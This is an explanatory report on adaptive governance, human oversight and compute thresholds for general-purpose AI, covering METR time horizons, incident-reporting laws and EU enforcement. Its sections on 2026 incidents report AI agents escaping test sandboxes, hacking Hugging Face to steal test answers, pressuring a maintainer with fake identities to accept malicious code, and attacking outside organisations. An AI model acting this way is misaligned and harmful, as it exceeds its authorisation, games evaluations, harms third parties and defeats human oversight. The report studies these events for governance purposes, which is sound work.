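# Adaptive governance and human oversight of general-purpose AI

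## General-purpose AI, adaptive governance and human oversight: the basic ideas

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do many kinds of work, from translating a letter to writing a computer program, without a separate system for each. Governments have been writing rules for it since the early 2020s, and adaptive governance and human oversight recur in those rules. In adaptive governance, rule-makers plan from the start to monitor the results of their rules and revise them. Human oversight means arrangements that let people monitor an AI system and correct, override or stop it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses both ideas, and the terms below largely follow its definitions.

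### The terms, with ChatGPT as the example

ChatGPT is a chat assistant that OpenAI, an American company, released in November 2022. It runs on a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks and which developers can build into many products. These models are usually large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT itself is a general-purpose AI system, meaning a product that is built on such a model and that people or firms use directly. The system adds features to the model, such as an interface, a memory of earlier conversations and access to web search. Other companies build the same model into their own products.

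Suppose an insurance company gives its claims department ChatGPT to draft letters to customers. OpenAI is the provider, the organisation that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. The insurer is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The claims manager who checks the drafts is the overseer, the person the insurer has assigned to exercise human oversight. One company can hold more than one role. An insurer that builds its own claims tool on OpenAI's model and puts it into service under its own name also becomes the provider of that tool, while OpenAI remains the provider of the model inside it.

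An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human direction between steps. The insurer is using an agent if it lets the assistant open the claim file, look up the policy, work out the payment and send the letter. Previously, somebody read everything before it was sent. With an agent, the claims manager may have to catch a mistake while the agent is working or find it in the records afterwards.

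### Why such systems are hard to regulate

Most product law starts from what a product is for. A law on toys can list the likely dangers in advance because the maker has a use in mind. ChatGPT has no single use. An insurance clerk, a pupil writing an essay and a fraudster composing messages may all use it. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its tiers of risk depended on how people would use a system, and the models beneath products like ChatGPT did not fit them. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) recounts that the negotiators had to add separate provisions for these models midway through. Reuel and Undheim think the law might have been largely ineffective for the models if they had spread only after it passed.

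The product also changes after people have come to rely on it, whereas a boiler that passes inspection is much the same a year later. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by the American nonprofit METR on what AI models can do, lists six OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, for the months between August 2025 and May 2026. An insurer that tested its assistant in the autumn could have had a different one by the spring without choosing to change it. A provider can also change what its product can do without training a new model from scratch. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, points to large gains from further training after the main run and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Rules based only on the scale of training will therefore miss some of these changes.

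Early rules also have to be written with little evidence. Xavier borrows the phrase "evidence dilemma" from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments that act early may entrench weak or badly aimed measures, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Criminals already use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, yet there is little systematic data on how often this happens or how badly it hurts people. Reuel and Undheim add that much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies, which have computing resources that universities lack, and that expert knowledge can be out of date within months.

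The rules themselves create a further difficulty. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that firms respond to risk categories by splitting up or rebranding their products to escape the strict ones, so that compliance rises while the harm moves somewhere less visible. Paz does not measure how often this happens, but the incentive is clear enough, and it gives regulators a reason to revisit even a rule that was right when they wrote it.

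### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. A technology is easy to change while it is young, but nobody yet knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are known, people have arranged their work and investments around it, and control has become expensive and slow. The insurer could drop its assistant in the first month at almost no cost. Three years later, it has stopped hiring clerks and customers expect an answer the same afternoon. A regulator who then discovers a pattern of wrong refusals has to consider how removing the assistant would affect everyone else's claims. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices whose errors they could detect early and correct cheaply, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve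 the problem.

The "pacing problem" occurs when regulatory systems fail to produce suitable measures by the time a fast-moving technology begins to affect society. Reuel and Undheim take the term from a 2019 article by Wendell Wallach and Gary Marchant, and use the AI Act as their example. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and the European Parliament approved the text in March 2024. Its duties were due to start between six and 36 months after publication.

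People often confuse the two problems, which need different remedies. A parliament that legislated twice as fast would narrow the gap between law and technology, but it would learn no sooner how AI affects the handling of insurance claims, and it might just entrench a bad rule earlier. To escape Collingridge's dilemma, lawmakers need a way to act before they know enough and revise their decisions later.

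### From fisheries to AI

Adaptive governance took shape in environmental management. Thomas Dietz, Elinor Ostrom and Paul Stern set it out in their 2003 article *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, which examines how communities manage resources that many people share and can exhaust. In one of their comparisons, lobster fishers in Maine had a strong influence on the rules that limited their catch, and they largely followed them. Officials set the rules for cod and similar fish using models that the fishers did not believe, and compliance was poor. Stocks of those fish declined while the lobster catch grew. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern concluded that governing a complex and changing system requires good information, ways to handle conflict and get people to comply, physical and technical infrastructure, and readiness for change, since some of the rules will turn out to be wrong.

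Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen applied a related idea to ordinary regulation in 2010, under the name "planned adaptation". They asked that a regulatory programme revise its rules when relevant new knowledge appears and take steps to produce such knowledge. In a survey of American environmental, health and safety regulation, they found few programmes that did both. The best-known example is the national air-quality standards. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review them every five years against the current science, and the government pays for much of the research behind each review.

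A review every five years suits air pollution because the effect of fine dust on the lungs stays the same between reviews, even as knowledge of it changes. An agency can also measure pollution with its own rooftop monitors. General-purpose AI itself changes between reviews, and the regulated companies own most of the tools for measuring it. The analogy therefore supports planned revision in principle more than any particular timetable.

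### Reuel and Undheim's proposal

Reuel and Undheim apply adaptive governance to generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and code. They describe traditional governance as slow, static and confined to a small set of actors, and want governance that is faster, adaptable and open to more actors. They argue that governments should impose binding minimum standards based on what they know now, and keep those standards open to improvement, rather than rely on purely voluntary guidelines.

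The proposals together form a cycle involving five groups: government, industry, academia, civil society and citizens. All five would monitor how well the current measures work, share what they learn and adapt. Government, industry and civil society would also provide the money, academia and civil society would challenge the system, and industry and academia would develop new technical tools.

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
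|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Track the effects of the rules; enter incidents and new AI developments in a central register; report harms | All five groups, with a legal duty on organisations to register |
| Judge | Review technical progress and recommend changes to the rules | Committees inside government, made up of permanent officials and invited outside experts |
| Revise | Change the rules through a shortened procedure, or in update rounds on fixed dates | Government, on the committees' recommendations |

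Wallach and Marchant had earlier proposed coordinating committees outside government. Reuel and Undheim would place them inside government so that their advice carries weight in rule-making. They also want AI officials in each sector's agency and a central AI officer for effects that cross sectors. In the insurance example, the insurer would enter a series of wrong refusals in the register, the insurance regulator's AI officials would bring it to the committee, and the committee could recommend a stricter rule without waiting for a new law. Governments could start with pilot programmes that cover a few measures.

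The scheme is weakest in the middle of the cycle. Reuel and Undheim describe government as a convenor and "not as the ultimate judge", but somebody has to decide whether three hundred wrong refusals justify a new rule, and they do not say what evidence would be enough. They are more open about other problems. Quick revision can leave loopholes and crowd out careful analysis, so they suggest outside reviews and set periods of public consultation. Businesses may not know what next year's rules will be, though published timetables, trials in controlled settings and transition periods would help. Regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry gains too much influence over its regulator, is harder to fix because frequent revision gives lobbyists more chances to influence the rules. The proposal's closest thing to a remedy is public funding and computing power for independent experts, modelled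 on the international climate panel.

They wrongly stated that the AI Act contains no provision for updating its compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a model falls under stricter rules. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the threshold by delegated act, without a new full legislative procedure.

### How much changes between two reviews

On how often the cycle should repeat, Xavier suggests a review every three or six months for public bodies that use AI, though he has not tested the idea. The best available numbers on the speed of change come from METR, the nonprofit that produced the list of models above.

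METR expresses what a model can do as a "time horizon". It pays skilled professionals to carry out a set of tasks and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, several times each, and METR fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon, the task length at which the chance is exactly one half. GPT-5, for instance, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes.

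In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the horizon on largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) over *m* months. The table's slower trend, one doubling every seven months, is the upper end of the long-run estimate that METR (2026) still defended in January.

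| Time between reviews | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 102 times | 11 times |

On the faster trend, an agent that could complete half-hour programming jobs 50% of the time when lawmakers settled a rule would complete five-hour jobs with the same success rate by the first yearly review, and fifty-hour jobs after two years.

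Estimates of the growth rate are more certain than estimates of any single model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size in the 3.6-month figure would put yearly growth between about eightfold and thirteenfold, a range that makes little difference to a regulator. By contrast, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty.

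The measure is also easy to misread. It does not measure how long an AI can work alone, since agents usually finish much faster than people do. It also does not mean that a firm can safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because half of the attempts at tasks of that length fail, and METR notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Finally, increasing the horizon by the same multiple is not always equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the tenfold increase from three minutes to thirty was much easier for AI than the one from thirty minutes to five hours.

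The larger limitation is the choice of tasks. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained, with answers that a computer can score. On tasks that require a model to read and operate a screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. Models also lag on work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above it" within a year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how agents perform in the company's own research. They completed 46% of the tasks that take people two to four hours, as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).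 On METR's checkable tasks, the best public models reach the same success rate on tasks that take people up to 27 hours.

A tenfold longer horizon therefore does not mean a tenfold larger risk, and it is of little use in judging letters to policyholders. The figures matter much more for rules on programming agents. By the time of a yearly review, the systems would have changed so much that the evidence behind the rule would describe a different kind of product. Even on the slower trend, the horizon would have more than tripled in that year.

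Adaptive governance depends on human oversight. The rules for the insurer's agent rely on a claims manager noticing when it turns down a valid claim, and the officials who later revise those rules rely on what claims managers and others have noticed and reported. Longer tasks make errors harder to notice. METR expects that an AI which needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, making each intervention more work. If the manager cannot follow what the agent did over fifty hours' worth of work, its errors are not recorded in the register, and the committee reviews the rule without knowing about them.

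## How regulators learn what AI systems are doing

Regulators rarely see an AI system at work inside a company. They learn about it when a developer reports an incident, a public institute tests the model, independent experts raise an alert, or regulators use legal powers to demand answers. Several of these channels were only months old in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations.

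### Incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be brief, but according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it must cover what happened, when, and whether the incident involved the use of a frontier model. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office may pass a developer's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but SB 53 gives it no power to test a model itself. The state's Attorney General enforces penalties of up to $1 million per violation against large developers that break the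 law (O'Melveny).

The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Tampering with a model, stealing it or losing control of it counts only if somebody is killed or injured. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the state's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The committee (2025) recorded that legislators had limited some categories in an earlier version of the bill to incidents that cause harm, and had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

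In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay". The Act uses this term for the most capable models, whose failures could affect the whole European market. Providers report to the AI Office, the European Commission's department for supervising these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary guide to compliance, does.

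| Rule | Type of incident | First report due within | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU, Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
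| EU, Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU, Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU, Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | AI Office |

Under the Code, the deadline for the initial report runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The provider must then update the report at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code. Meta declined in 2025, so it is bound only by the Act's vaguer wording.

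These duties apply to severe events. The wrongly refused insurance claims in the earlier example would not count in California or New York, and would count in the EU only if the refusals broke a law protecting fundamental rights, such as a ban on discrimination. The AI Office has opened other channels for reporting smaller problems. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model.

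### Tests by public institutes

Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, whereas public institutes try to find out earlier what a model can do. The best known, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), was founded in November 2023 and tests advanced models before their release when developers agree. Developers also let AISI switch off the filters that block dangerous requests so that it can measure a model's full abilities. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Incident-reporting laws would reveal that tendency only after the model acted on it outside a simulation.

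The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI has about £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. That spring, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the model was announced. The European Commission still lacked access. In late May its officials planned a trip to San Francisco to learn more about Mythos and request access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

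AISI's privileged access to models depends on goodwill, because no law requires developers to provide it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that in September the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. AISI also has no power to act on what it finds, and it states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not wish to impose requirements on developers.

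### Alerts and the AI Office's powers

The AI Office can compel answers. Since 2 August 2026 it has had powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the Act provides for several steps:

1. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", an informal exchange with the provider.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission can formally request the documents that the Act obliges the provider to keep, and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It must state the purpose and set a deadline. A provider that ignores the first request gets a second one, and after that it risks a fine, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains.
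3. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand technical access, including to source code.
4. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.

Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

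The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can start this process. Under Article 90, it may send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and reasons. The Commission then informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and may use its powers to investigate, but the Panel cannot force it to act. Under the Act, an alert is a ground for evaluating a model without first finding the provider's answers insufficient. The Panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the Panel needs for its own work.

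### The first enforcement case

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had breached its systems and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. KQED reports that OpenAI came forward days later. OpenAI had traced the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. During an internal cybersecurity test, agents using these models had left their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, in effect to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing, and Meta disclosed a similar breakout.

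California's reporting law did not apply to the OpenAI hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured. None of the summer's other breakouts triggered the law either. OpenAI opposed the law before it passed but has since asked California to strengthen it, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

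OpenAI had notified the European Commission's AI Office of the Hugging Face incident, and by 31 July officials were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered how developers protected their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety advice, and how they monitored the use of their models after release. She did not name the recipients. Some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

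Another case followed within weeks. On 8 September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German website. The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying, "We have seen many losses of control recently."

By 9 October it was public that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those that had to answer (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The dates are a little unclear because the subjects Virkkunen listed in October match those of the August requests, while later press reports date the two companies' requests to October.

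In November, three months after its first requests, the Commission asked both companies for more information. It was still asking for basic facts such as the number of incidents. It also wanted to know where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

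On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, though officially it was still assessing the replies. Nearly five months had passed since Hugging Face's announcement. If the trend METR measured for software tasks held, the length of task an agent can complete would have grown about two and a half times in that period. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because the AI Office had no enforcement powers when the incidents happened and a fine has to survive a challenge in court. Still, any findings will describe models that the companies have largely replaced.

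### Does the Act cover tests inside a company?

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover them. The Commission seems to be considering a different reading. According to Stanciuc's summary of a Bloomberg report, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

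The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. That duty would mean little if nothing a company did before release could breach it. OpenAI also described only one of the two models as "pre-release", and the case for exempting work done before release is much weaker for a model already on the market. The Act also excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, but its drafters had planned trials in mind, and an agent's accidental escape onto the internet does not fit that description well.

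Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI was required to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may not be covered. The most obvious example would be an escape that involved only an unreleased model. A provider could also dispute whether a hack is a "serious incident". The Act's definition lists death, damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only the Code mentions cybersecurity breaches by name, and companies can decline to sign it. If hacks don't count as serious incidents under the Act, the EU will depend on companies to voluntarily disclose the kind of incident that dominated 2026.

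### The UK institute's own incident

AISI had its own incident on July 28, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, explains that agents had been working on a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and the developers' filters switched off. One agent had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and had used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

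AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the challenge, which it had given to seven models. It found 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, spread across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agents to conclude that the challenge had no permitted solution. The runs were also not independent, because some agents reused what an earlier one had left online. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

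The institute's account of the causes illustrates the pacing problem on a small scale. With earlier models, its staff had judged that the benefits of open internet access outweighed the risk, and they did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. They also had no monitoring designed to track a test while it ran. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it three days later.

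AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and committed to three changes. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation. New monitoring can flag or block an action during a test. Test designers assume that a model may go beyond its task, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task has a permitted solution. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that these changes were in place and that most testing could resume. The revision took about nine weeks. AISI could move faster than the Commission because it could change its own procedures without anyone's consent. It also had detailed records of every run, whereas the AI Office had to request such records from the companies.

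### Gaps in the information

Most of what authorities learned about the summer's breakouts came from the companies responsible. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, but OpenAI identified its own models as the source. Outside investigators later published more details of that hack. Uuk reports that an open letter from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, objects that the most demanding duties in the EU's system also rest on providers' own declarations. This gives developers a reason not to search hard for incidents, because those that search hardest end up with the most to report.

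AISI's experience suggests that a less thorough search would miss many incidents. The alert led its staff to one run, and they learned that there were ten only by reviewing all 122. AISI has since begun to audit its past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. A 72-hour reporting deadline does not help uncover such incidents, since it starts only when the developer knows of them. It would have made no difference during the months-long breakout that, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's agents had been involved in before they attacked Hugging Face.

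Regulators have the least information about models that companies use only internally. In California, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The legislature removed the assessments from the public disclosure requirements, and the summaries are confidential. The summaries are better than nothing, but they cover only the risks that the developer has thought of, in the developer's words. AISI now considers internal research a setting where harm may arise, because agents there can be highly capable and work with fewer restrictions than the public versions.

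Regulators need staff who can interpret the information they receive, even when it is complete. AISI has recruited well despite paying less than the private sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Office's power to evaluate a model is of little use without a team that can examine hundreds of long agent runs, as AISI's staff had to do in July by running automated scans and reading the runs themselves.

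### Independent verification

The open letter calls on EU leaders to build the capacity to check providers' claims, such as those about training computation and evaluation results. It also calls for the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest involving private firms. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, could become the industry's common tool and make it cheaper to start new testing firms, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify firms that meet a set standard. They also recommend research into how to identify agents and trace their actions, which would reduce the need to rely on developers' own accounts.

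One objection to thorough testing is its cost, since it requires computing power and scarce experts. AISI's budget gives an idea of the sums involved. The objection is weak for developers, because California's and New York's strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It is more serious for governments, which compete with those companies for staff. Private testing firms would ease the shortage, but if developers choose and pay them, the firms will have a reason to be lenient. Certification would therefore need to cover independence as well as skill.

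Developers also worry about confidentiality. Incident reports can contain trade secrets, and a detailed account of how an agent got past security measures could help an attacker. California therefore exempts the reports from its public records law. According to CalMatters (2025), even legislators and the governor may receive redacted versions. These risks are a good reason to limit who sees the details, but a government evaluator or a certified firm can check them under a duty of secrecy. The restrictions are a bigger problem for outside researchers, who cannot look for patterns across reports they never see. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year. However, the summer's hacks did not count as critical safety incidents, so the first summary may well omit the most important cases of 2026.

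The events of July add a safety problem to those of money and secrecy. Testers often need a model without its filters to find out what it can do, which makes the test itself dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. Each new organisation with this kind of access is another place from which an agent could escape, so whoever certifies the testers will have to inspect their containment before trusting their results.

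## Thresholds that decide which models and changes the rules cover

Under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI's duty to report the attack on Hugging Face depended on whether its models counted as posing "systemic risk". That classification is based mainly on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. California's law uses the same measure but sets the threshold ten times as high. Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

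### Calculating training compute

A large language model contains parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. It learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. With *P* parameters and *D* training tokens, the total is roughly

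*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

The formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) as an approximation for some models that use all their parameters on every token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but only 38% of California's 10^26. The AI Act therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, whereas the model would not be enough to bring Meta under California's law.

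Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission accepts any method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. At that margin, a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations might be above the EU's threshold.

The total includes later training by the same developer and the computation used to generate private training data, even data the developer discarded. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments. In distillation, where a developer trains a model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model, it also excludes the parent's training. A company can therefore distil a capable small model from someone else's large one and stay well below the threshold.

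A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training begins. The provider may use evidence such as benchmark scores to argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission doesn't accept safety measures as a reason for exemption, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

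### Why a fixed line ages

The computation that developers use to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. At that rate, the largest training run grows tenfold in about 17 months, so a threshold that only the biggest developers can reach soon covers many others. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and it estimated that two of them exceeded 10^26. It could not rule out that another 22 models had also exceeded 10^25.

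Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many models will pass the higher threshold. The forecasters projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time. They assumed that the training compute of other models, relative to the largest run, would be distributed much as it had been since 2010, with some adjustment for competition at the top.

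| Notable models above 10^26 operations | Low scenario | Middle scenario | High scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The forecast counts each new training run once, even if the developer later builds many versions on it. It also covers only "notable" models, such as record-setting or widely used ones, so the true totals will be higher.

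The first of these dates is now weeks away, but public data are too sparse to show which scenario was right. Epoch had no figure for eight of the 33 models on its 2025 list and inferred only that they were probably above the line. In its key figures for 2026, it still lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If fivefold annual growth had continued, somebody would have trained a model with 2.5 × 10^27 operations by July 2026. Either growth has slowed or, more likely, developers disclose less. Bertuzzi (2026), who reports on AI law for the news service MLex, wrote in April that tens of models would probably cross the EU's line in the coming months. The Act obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which should eventually give a better count than outside estimates.

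Developers also learn to get more out of the same computation. Epoch tested how well benchmark scores predict training compute, using models whose compute it already knew. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the EU's threshold, but it scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model trained with 4.6 times its actual compute. Such estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so neither case proves much by itself, but they do suggest that regulators could struggle to tell from a model's performance whether it is just below or just above the threshold.

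The growing number of models is a reason to raise the threshold, but better training methods are a reason to lower it. The right choice depends on what the rules are for. If they are meant to cover the most advanced models of the day, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. If they are meant to catch a particular danger, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, it should fall as training a model with that ability takes less compute. The AI Act is closer to the first purpose. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission expects that level to change over time. Llama 3.1 405B, which used less than a tenth of Grok 4's training compute, no longer fits that description well.

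No adjustment to a training threshold can account for computation at the time of use, which lets a model solve harder problems without further training. For this reason, Epoch AI did not try to infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their scores. Computation at the time of use is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

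### Moving the line

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission "shall" amend the EU's threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, so it has a duty as well as a power to do so. A delegated act is quick by legislative standards, and it keeps a single number that every developer can check.

The Commission has been slow to use the power. In 2025, France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision, as MLex reported. In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had not committed to a change, and the consolidated text of 27 July kept the threshold at 10^25.

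There are good reasons to be cautious about moving a threshold. A developer plans a large training run months in advance and wants to know which rules will apply when it ends. Governments may also want to move the threshold for reasons unrelated to risk. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large 2, from France's leading AI company, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. By Epoch's estimates, raising the EU's threshold to California's level would have exempted at least 23 of the 33 models on the 2025 list, including Mistral Large 2.

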